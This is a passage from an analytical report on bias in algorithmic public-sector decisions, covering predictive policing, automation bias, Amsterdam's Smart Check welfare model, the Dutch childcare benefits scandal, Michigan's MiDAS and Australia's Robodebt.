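It is harder to tell whether deployed systems behave like the simulations. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly selected days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's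 areas as in the analyst's, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did, but weak evidence about feedback. The algorithm used burglaries and car thefts reported by the public, and the days with and without the algorithm drew on the same growing body of records, so any drift would have affected both. The study also can't show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. The Markup (2021) attributes the study to PredPol's founders.

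The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American jurisdictions. The predictions were concentrated in areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 police departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. If predictions don't lead to extra arrests, they can't create a feedback loop through arrest data. However, nearly every department refused to disclose how officers had responded to the predictions, so the officers may have ignored them.

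Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found effects on both crime and arrests in a large American jurisdiction. In late 2019 the police there changed the list of crimes that PredPol used. The software kept generating predictions from the old list, although patrols no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare places that patrols were told to visit with similar places that the software had picked but patrols were never told about.

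Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the places on the patrol maps, according to Jabri's 2021 version of the paper. Such a drop lowers later predictions, so the loop corrects itself. But calls about gunfire, which the software also used, rose, possibly because residents are more willing to call when police are nearby. Traffic incidents may have risen too. The direction of feedback therefore depends on whether patrols mainly prevent an offence or reveal it. The patrols also widened a racial gap, because arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people with no clear fall among Black people.

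None of these studies followed a deployed model through repeated retraining. The evidence for the runaway loop still comes from mathematics and simulation, although real patrols do change some of the records the loop depends on.

### Officials who confirm the score

When a benefit investigation depends on judgement, an official who has seen the score may base the decision on it. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the model flagged 1,210 claims, 970 of which were actually correct. If officials upheld every flag without properly checking, the database would record all 1,210 claims as wrong. Every flag would then appear to be right, and the model's next version would learn from data that included 970 correct claims labelled as wrong.

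*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite warning signs, or to stop looking for them. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for both.

Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10, supposedly 95% accurate at predicting performance. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between trusting the score and trusting the evaluation.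 In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a Dutch or a Moroccan surname. The table shows how often participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Moroccan surname | Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 904 citizens, 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 8.6% |
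| 1,345 civil servants, 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

Automation bias did not appear in any of the experiments. Most people overrode the score whatever its source, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than the consultants.

The evidence for selective adherence comes only from the second experiment and is weak. By the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Most of the gap also came from people who thought they were following consultants. These people dismissed 12.9% of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 6.2% of the Dutch ones, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among those who saw an algorithm's score.

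The third experiment took place weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. The participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, because a panel with links to the government had invited them.

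These experiments may understate automation bias in ordinary work. Participants saw the contrary evidence beside the score, whereas an official with a thick file has to search for it. Participants also had not seen the system be right day after day. Earlier studies did find automation bias in aviation and health care, where people routinely use reliable systems.

Officials' actual decisions provide some support for selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where judges had to consider risk scores before deciding whether to release defendants. The judges overrode low scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

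In a more recent experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), 124 Dutch police officers trusted and followed an AI system's recommendations more when these matched their own professional judgement. Explanations of the recommendations made no difference. Such officers don't defer blindly, but if a model has learned from their colleagues' prejudices, they may agree with it in the cases where it is wrong.

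### People who absorb a model's bias

Officials may also carry a model's bias into decisions they make without it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people 12 faces and asked whether they were, on average, more sad or more happy. People chose "sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. When new participants repeatedly saw the network's answers, their own share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. Interacting with other people did not produce a comparable shift.

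In another experiment, participants saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. Afterwards, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a separate task, however, an accurate system improved people's judgements.

Quick judgements about faces differ greatly from benefit decisions, in which officials have documents and rules to consult. Still, the results raise a problem for agencies that use experienced staff to check a model. If those staff have worked with the model's scores for years, their opinions and the labels they produce are no longer fully independent of it.

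### Does a human final decision protect people?

A biased model can do harm even when a human makes the final decision, though agencies often cite human review in the model's defence, as the Swedish Social Insurance Agency did. Reviewers who see only flagged cases won't find the ones the model missed, and an innocent person who is flagged still has to go through the investigation. Review can prevent a wrongful final decision, but only under certain conditions.

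Reviewers need information that the model did not have, or a way to discover that its data are wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had made their screening tool show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the caller's account and other records as well as the score. This was a favourable test, however, because the workers had no reason to make the same errors as the faulty tool, whereas they might share a prejudice that biased a score.

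Reviewers also need time. One person spending an hour on each of the 1,210 flagged claims would need about 30 working weeks. At five minutes each, the job would take two and a half weeks, but five minutes may not be enough to request a document, let alone hear the claimant's explanation.

Incentives matter because an official who clears a fraudulent claim may get the blame when someone discovers it, while a wrongly upheld flag may never come to light unless the claimant appeals. Let $q$ be the chance that a flagged claim really is wrong, $m$ the official's expected blame for clearing a wrong claim, and $w$ the expected blame for upholding a false flag. An official who wants to avoid blame will clear the claim only if

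$$q < \frac{w}{w+m}$$

If $m$ is ten times $w$, the official clears only claims with less than a 9% chance of being wrong. In the example, flagged claims have a 20% chance of being wrong on average, so an official who learns nothing new about them will uphold every flag.

Review can increase inequality between groups even when it reduces the total number of errors. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in one group but only 40% in the other, because they find accusations against the second group more believable. Review reduces the number of wrongful decisions from 200 to 80, but 60 of those 80 are now in the second group, whereas the model's errors were evenly split.

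The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness won't help much if reviewers lack the time or evidence to reach a different conclusion. An agency can test whether reviewers overrule wrong scores by deliberately inserting some and comparing how many they catch in each group. It can also have some officials decide cases without seeing the score, which provides a comparison and labels that the score has not directly influenced.

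## Which biases to expect in a given algorithm

A model trained on prejudiced officials' decisions will probably treat the people they distrusted harshly, but one trained on the results of their searches may treat the same people leniently. Knowing that the officials were prejudiced is therefore not enough to predict whom a model will treat badly. Five questions about the data help to tell such cases apart. An agency can answer most of them before training a model, using its own files and conversations with the staff who filled them in.

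### Five questions

1. What is the label, and who produced it? If the label records an official's decision or opinion, the model will pick up that official's leanings. If it is a stand-in such as spending, look for people who generate less of it for the same need. Bagattini and Shao (2025), in *Prejudiced Futures?*, give an example from energy planning. Households that can't afford much electricity use less of it, so a forecast based on past use may underestimate what they need.
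2. Whose outcomes did nobody observe? If officials checked a distrusted group on weaker evidence, a model trained on their findings may rate the group as safer (the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described). If the developer treated every unchecked case as correct, extra checks make a group look worse.
3. Which groups are scarce, or recorded differently? Scarcity makes scores unreliable without pushing them in a predictable direction. Differences in recording can push them. A person who arrived in the country last year has a short file, and whether the model treats a short file as a warning depends on who else has one.
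4. Do the model's outputs feed later training? They do if the score determines which cases officials check, or if the officials who write the labels have seen it. An existing difference between groups may then persist or grow.
5. Does the population in use differ from the one in training? If errors are rarer in use, all the scores will be too high. If only one group's circumstances have changed, the scores will go wrong mainly for that group.

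The answers can imply opposite biases. Checking members of a distrusted group on weaker evidence can make the group look safer, but wrongful findings against them can cancel that effect, as planted contraband did in the police example. An agency can't predict the direction of the bias until it measures how often its investigators reach wrong findings.

### Six common systems

The table applies the questions to six kinds of system. The last one is not trained on data, but its author's assumptions can have much the same effect as biased labels.

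| System | Most likely bias | Likely direction | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score trained on past investigations | Selective labels combined with label bias | Uncertain: lenient to over-checked groups if findings are accurate, harsh if investigators decide doubtful cases against them | Investigate a random sample of all claims without showing investigators the score, then compare false positive rates |
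| Need predicted from past spending | Label bias, because spending is a proxy for need | Too low for people with poor access to services | Compare the actual needs of people in different groups who have the same score |
| Patrol allocation | Feedback loop | Too many patrols where police already record most crime, especially for offences that only patrols discover | Patrol some places at random and compare discoveries per patrol |
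| Face matching | Under-representation | More false matches for groups that are scarce in the training photographs | Search for photographs of known people at the threshold used in practice, and report errors by ethnicity and sex together |
| Case-note summariser | Associations learned from prose, which lead to omissions | Varies by model: Gemma played down women's needs, while Llama 3 showed no difference in Rickman's test | Change only the person's sex, and compare the differences with those between repeated summaries of identical notes |
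| Hand-written eligibility rule | The author's assumptions | Harsh on people who share a trait that the author found suspicious | Run the rule on everyone, compare groups, and check a random sample to see whether each factor really predicts errors |

The expected direction of bias is fairly reliable for spending, because poor access nearly always lowers spending, but for face matching it depends on the product and its settings. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test of British police's current software reports that they run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, and that the software wrongly returned some groups more often. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the intended replacement has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups.

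A test on photographs covers only the software, so it cannot show whether investigators understand what a match means. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further enquiries before an arrest, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story.

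### A hand-written rule: Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the education agency DUO used a hand-written risk profile to help decide whose address to check. The profile gave more points to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents.

For a rule like this, we need to ask whose beliefs the author wrote down, instead of asking about labels. DUO based the profile on its investigators' "experience", according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* cites a report by the consultancy PwC, which found that people knew as early as 2010 that DUO staff mainly chose vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. This did not lead anyone to re-examine the profile.

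Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, looked for the bias without using anyone's ethnicity. Their program starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly splits the group in which "high risk" flags vary most, putting similar students together, and then checks the differences on data it has not used. For 2014 it found three clusters:

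| Cluster | Flagged as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The middle column is weak evidence of bias, because the program sorted students by the same three facts that the rule used to score them and was almost bound to find a cluster with many flags. The evidence of ethnic bias is in the last column, which comes from totals supplied by the national statistics office. An agency that is not allowed to record ethnicity can ask for similar totals. It needs them because the clusters alone would have shown only that the rule worked as its author intended.

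Those figures also can't show whether the profile found real misuse, because DUO had outcomes for only the 3,179 students it had reviewed, out of nearly 300,000 in the two years studied. After the news broke, the minister withdrew the profile and told DUO to select students at random. Random selection will also show how common misuse is in each group.

### Which bias does the most damage?

An agency with little time needs to know which problem to look for first. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared three problems by deliberately damaging training data. They used seven data sets popular in fairness research, five of them tables and two of them collections of medical images. In some runs they deleted members of a disadvantaged group. In others they gave the unfavourable label to some members of that group who belonged in the favourable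 class, such as good credit risks. They left the test data intact and never gave the models the group variable.

The table shows the gap between groups in how often the models correctly classified people who belonged in the favourable class. In the first row, the gap rose from 1 to 48 percentage points when every ill woman in the training data was labelled "healthy". Proxy strength measures how well the remaining features predict a person's group, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction.

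| Data and disadvantaged group | Undamaged data | Whole group deleted | A fifth of favourable labels wrong | All favourable labels wrong | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Local crime rates, non-white areas | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
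| Credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, African Americans | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Deleting the whole group widened only two of the eight gaps by more than chance would explain, and narrowed one. Wrong labels did more damage than deletion. In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as deleting all the women.

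Proxies for group membership largely determined how much harm the wrong labels did. If the features reveal a person's group, the model can apply the false pattern to that group alone; otherwise the error spreads to everyone. In the employment data, the model became worse at recognising employed people in both groups, so the gap between them stayed small. A small gap doesn't prove that the labels are sound. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the group, wrong labels widened the gap less.

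Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that if a group's labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence for this is thin. With a fifth of the labels wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but only one of those six differences was larger than its standard deviation across repeated runs. It is easier to accept their practical advice that an agency with only a few carefully checked cases from a small group should use them to test the model rather than train it.

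### How far the experiments generalise

The finding about labels probably applies widely. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline regions in medical images. Training on systematically biased labels widened the performance gap between age groups by 66%, even though the training data were balanced by age. Testing on biased labels can also exaggerate a disparity as well as hide one. In this study, it made the original model's gap look 40% larger than it was.

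The reassuring result about scarcity may not apply elsewhere. Ceccon and colleagues deleted people at random, so unless they deleted the whole group, those who remained were still typical of it. Rotterdam's 52 young welfare recipients came from investigations that may have targeted particular kinds of people, and the city's model could use their age directly. Deletion also does little harm when both groups follow the same pattern, because the model can learn it from the majority. It would do much more harm to a group like the seasonal farm workers, whose pattern is the opposite of everyone else's.

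The mislabelling was also random, whereas officials tend to make the same mistakes about the same kinds of people. The "undamaged" test data were the original records, including any errors they already had. None of the experiments covered selective labels or feedback loops, and none used data from an agency's fraud investigations.

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a *data bias profile* with one number for each of the three problems. Group sizes and proxy strength are easy to measure. For label bias, they measure how much harder it is for a model to tell favourable from unfavourable cases in the disadvantaged group, since random mislabelling blurs the difference.

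The profile might not reveal consistent mistakes. For example, if investigators always recorded fraud when two sisters shared a flat, the labels would be wrong but easy to predict. The researchers acknowledge that their numbers may not distinguish biased data from real differences between groups, and they set no threshold for excessive bias. A high number is a good reason to recheck some labels by hand, but labels may still need rechecking when the number is low.

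### Amsterdam's first model

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, is a good test of the five questions because the city measured its caseworkers' errors as well as the model's. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model did not use gender, nationality or age, and its developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

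The city wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations, so it compared *false positive shares*, the proportion of all applicants in a group whom the model or the caseworkers wrongly flagged. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men.

The first model did the opposite. When the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

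This looks like bias reversal, which could have happened if caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds. The labels seem to allow for this, because they can't simply record the decision to investigate. Only a little over half of the investigated cases were labelled "investigation-worthy".

The error rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model also fit this explanation. They imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases in the data had the label, compared with 47% of the Dutch cases.

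But other causes would produce the same figures. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more errors, for instance because the forms were not in their first language. Or investigators may have judged them more harshly in doubtful cases, which is easy to do when the label is as subjective as "investigation-worthy". To find out whether bias reversal was the cause, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of applications, ideally with the applicants' nationality hidden.

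### Reweighting the data

The city tried to remove the bias against people with non-Western nationalities by changing how much each past case counted in training. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose there are 100 cases in each group, and that 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones have the label. To make both groups look equally risky, the developer can use these weights:

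| Group | Weight of each labelled case | Weight of each unlabelled case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Western | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Each group now has a labelled total of 50 out of 100. The method produces this result whether the original difference came from prejudice or from a real difference in errors.

Because nationality was not a feature, the new weights could affect scores only through other facts associated with it, so they would also change the scores of anyone else who shared those facts. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that migrant women could still face discrimination even if results were equal for migrants overall.

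On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationals. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then put the model into live use.

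### What happened in the pilot

Between June and August 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The disparities had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

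The excess flags have a likely explanation. Over half of the training cases were positive, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. If the investigated cases differed from ordinary ones only in this proportion, a score $s$ from the model corresponds to a true chance $s'$ given by

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{0.07/0.93}{0.5/0.5}$$

An applicant who scored 0.56, the city's threshold, would then have only about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy. The threshold would have had to be about 0.94 to pick out people whose chance was 56%. These figures are rough, because the caseworkers' 7% may not be the true rate, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low.

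Nobody has established why the disparities reversed, and a low threshold doesn't explain it. Part of the change may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants and half of the applicants were women, a difference of 22% between the sexes would arise by luck about one time in ten. The people who applied in summer 2023 may also have differed from those who applied during the pandemic. Reweighting could have had side effects in a new population, although the city had adjusted only for nationality, not sex.

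The investigators' judgements could also have created some of the disparity. A flag counted as false when they decided the application did not warrant investigation. If they gave women and Dutch nationals the benefit of the doubt more often, the model would seem to wrongly flag those groups more often, even if it had treated everyone alike.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023, the Pulitzer Center reports. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

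### What the five questions would have predicted

Asking about the population the model would be used on would have given the clearest warning. The gap between half and 7% was visible before the pilot and implied that the model would flag too many people unless the city raised the threshold.

The questions about labels and missing outcomes would have led to conflicting predictions. Someone who considered only who produced the labels would have expected the model to copy the caseworkers and be harsh on Dutch nationals and women. The first model was biased in the opposite direction, as someone who asked whose outcomes were missing would have predicted, though possibly for the wrong reason. Since the sizes of the two effects were unknown, a forecaster should have said that the direction of the bias was uncertain and that the city needed a random sample.

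Asking which groups were scarce in the data would at least have led the city to count the parents, or the migrant women, among the 3,400 cases. The city says its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Feedback was not yet a concern, because the pilot ended before anyone retrained the model on its results.

No one could have predicted from the five questions that the disparities would reverse, because the questions concern the data and the developers had since changed the weights. A correction that works on one set of applications may not work on the next. The city could have treated the reweighted model as a new one and tested it on fresh applications, again without consequences for the applicants, before using it to refer anyone to an investigator.

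The questions also don't compare the model with the alternative. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in that process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

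## Wrongful accusation, wrongful refusal and missed cases

When Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, it counted every needless investigation as one error, whether the investigator only looked at a bank statement or visited the applicant's home. An agency has to distinguish between these cases to weigh errors by their harm.

### What happens to people

An authority makes a *wrongful accusation* when it treats someone who is neither a cheat nor a debtor as one. It makes a *wrongful refusal* when it denies, cuts or stops something a person is entitled to. A *missed case* is a real problem that the authority does not act on, such as a child in danger or a gang that collects benefits under stolen names.

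These three errors don't match the statistical categories exactly. When a model wrongly flags a claim, its error statistics count one false positive, whatever the office does next. One office may ask for a payslip and close the file when it arrives. Another may demand €5,000. A third may stop the payments while it investigates, leaving the claimant unable to pay her rent.

A correct flag can also lead to a wrongful accusation. If a parent forgot to sign a form, a model can correctly flag the application as inaccurate, and the office can then wrongly treat the parent as a fraudster. A refusal can result from a score that is too low, as with the American health software that underestimated Black patients' needs.

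### The cost rule

How sure should an office be before it acts? Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is wrong, $C_{FP}$ the harm done by a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the harm done by a false negative. Flagging the claim does harm if the claim is correct, so the expected harm is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving it alone does harm if the claim is wrong, so the expected harm is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the better choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, which means

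$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Only the ratio between the two harms matters:

| How bad a false positive is, compared with a missed case | Flag only if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| One ninth as bad | 10% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Three times as bad | 75% |
| Nine times as bad | 90% |

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, that ratio implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 91%.

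The rule has the same form as the earlier one for an official who wants to avoid blame, but it counts the harm to everyone. It requires real probabilities, and a model's raw scores may not be accurate ones. At Amsterdam's threshold, the true chance that a case needed investigating may have been only about 9%. Acting on a 9% chance makes sense only if a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, and nothing suggests that the city believed this.

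Each step an office takes also needs its own threshold. A 20% chance of error, as in the earlier example of 10,000 claims, may justify a letter asking for a payslip, but it would be a poor reason to stop someone's income.

### Why agencies set the threshold too low

An agency can follow the cost rule and still treat people badly if it leaves some of the costs out. Suppose that each check costs €100 in staff time and recovers €2,000 when the claim is wrong. Let $h$ be the harm to an innocent claimant, expressed in euros. A false positive then costs $100 + h$. A missed case costs €1,900, because the agency loses €2,000 but saves the cost of the check. The rule gives

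$$p > \frac{100+h}{2000+h}$$

If the agency ignores $h$, it will check anyone with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The threshold should be 37% if a check typically causes €1,000 of harm, and 81% if it causes €8,000. Even these thresholds are too low, because they count recovered money as pure gain, although paying it back also hurts the claimant.

If the agency collects an average of €300 from each person it wrongly accuses, perhaps because few of them manage to appeal, each false accusation earns it a net €200. The agency would then gain financially by accusing everybody.

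Real agencies have had incentives like this. Michigan's annual income from unemployment fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million after the state automated its accusations, according to Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Neither fact proves that officials wanted to accuse innocent people, but this kind of accounting does not reveal wrongful accusations.

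### Which systems learned from data

The best-known disasters in automated administration mostly involved fixed rules, and only the Dutch case says anything about machine learning.

| System | Did it learn from data? | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit risk model, from 2013 | Partly: it had self-learning elements | Wrongful accusation |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | No: programmed rules | Wrongful accusation |
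| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | No: an averaging formula | Wrongful accusation |
| Relief grant checks, South Africa, from 2020 | No: bank and database checks | Wrongful refusal |
| Home care formula, Arkansas, 2016–2018 | No: a fixed formula, though it drew on earlier statistical studies of care | Wrongful refusal |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so honest parents often have to repay some of the money.

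In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the benefit, began using a "risk classification model" to choose applications for checking. One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and Amnesty International found that people without it received higher risk scores. A family's payments were suspended as soon as its application was selected. The official who then reviewed the file could not see why the model had selected it, and parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer.

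The model caused only part of the scandal. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a report by the national statistics office, CBS, dates the problems from about 2004, nine years before the model existed. Officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspects. A parliamentary investigation criticised them for assuming that 80% of the recipients were fraudsters, as Gilman notes. Under the cost rule, an official who believes this will find an accusation reasonable even if a false accusation is almost four times as bad as a missed fraud. The model affected who came under suspicion, and its use of nationality made the selection discriminatory, but nobody has established how many of the victims it selected.

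The repayment rules caused much of the harm. Under an "all-or-nothing" approach, the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit if a signature was missing or a parent had not paid their full contribution. For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive €10,800 in benefit and have to pay the other €1,200 itself. If the family paid only €1,100, a proportional reduction would require it to repay €900, but under the all-or-nothing approach it had to repay the full €10,800.

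If officials had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, a debt above €3,000 automatically counted as deliberate or grossly negligent, and the parents lost the right to pay in instalments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more.

The model was built to find inaccurate applications, and this family's application was inaccurate. Even if the developers had removed every false positive, the family would still have faced a ruinous demand.

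### How many victims, and how much debt

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Their average award was about €40,400. The minimum was €30,000, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

These figures don't measure how many false positives the model produced, because they include parents who got into trouble before 2013 and because the government recognises victims by how officials treated them. One criterion is whether the authority stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case.

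The total is also disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without good reason. The responsible minister rejected this in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The dispute is partly about parents who lost the benefit for supposedly failing to answer a letter. The minister argued that mailing records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to reopen the cases, so the true number will probably remain unknown.

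The debts are easier to measure. By February 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million in parents' debts and arrears, most of it connected with the scandal, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). About €160 million of this went to private creditors. Some families would have owed some of this money even without the tax authority's demands.

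### Did the accusations separate families?

Many Dutch people believe that the scandal caused the state to take children from their parents. Between 2015 and 2021, the authorities placed 1,675 of the nearly 60,000 children of recognised victims in care. The justice inspectorate, Inspectie JenV (2023), reports that affected families were on average four times as likely to have a child under court-ordered supervision or guardianship.

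Neither figure shows that the accusations were the cause. CBS found that these families already had more child protection measures before the tax authority wronged them. They were more often single-parent families with low incomes, two traits associated with such measures.

CBS then compared nearly 5,000 affected parents with similar unaffected parents and followed them for three years. It found no evidence that the scandal had led to additional measures, and its report concluded that being a victim did not raise the risk of such measures. CBS withdrew that conclusion in January 2023.

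A study of this size can easily miss a real effect. If 4% of the families in two groups of 5,000 faced a child protection measure, chance alone could shift the difference by about 0.8 percentage points, or nearly 40 families. CBS also didn't know how much each family owed, so it had to treat a demand for €1,500 like one for €50,000.

A later government commission interviewed parents and children, read their files, and concluded that in nearly all these families the scandal had damaged home life so badly that it led to a child's removal. Interviews can reveal a chain of events that statistics miss, but these interviews were with families who had lost a child, so they can't show how often an accusation had this effect. It is reasonable to believe that the scandal led to some children being taken from their parents, but the number is unknown.

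### Michigan and Australia: the trouble with averages

MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, took over unemployment fraud detection in Michigan in October 2013. The state's unemployment agency laid off nearly its entire fraud investigation unit. Over the next two years, the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, in most cases with no human involvement, and demanded up to four times the original benefit plus interest.

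One of the system's rules spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks, reporting no earnings in them. The system would divide her $6,000 by 13 and attribute $462 to each week, so her truthful reports would look false.

The system then posted questions to her online account and gave her ten days to reply. Failure to reply counted as fraud. Because the system was searching claims from the previous six years, many of the accused no longer had a reason to check their accounts, and the agency did not write, email or call to tell them. Those who found out in time could appeal, but the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

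Auditors later reviewed over 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. At this error rate, the accusations would do more good than harm only if missing a fraud were over 13 times as bad as falsely accusing someone. The state seized tax refunds and wages, and prosecutors charged some innocent people with crimes. Gilman's article gives the number of bankruptcies as more than 1,000 in one place and more than 11,000 in another, so the scale of the financial damage is uncertain.

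Australia made a similar mistake in its Robodebt scheme. The government took people's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and received benefits in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government then asked for repayment unless the person could produce payslips that were often several years old.

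In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million of it. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to add A$475 million. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving such demands. Such testimony shows how severe the harm can be, but it can't be used to estimate how many people were harmed this way.

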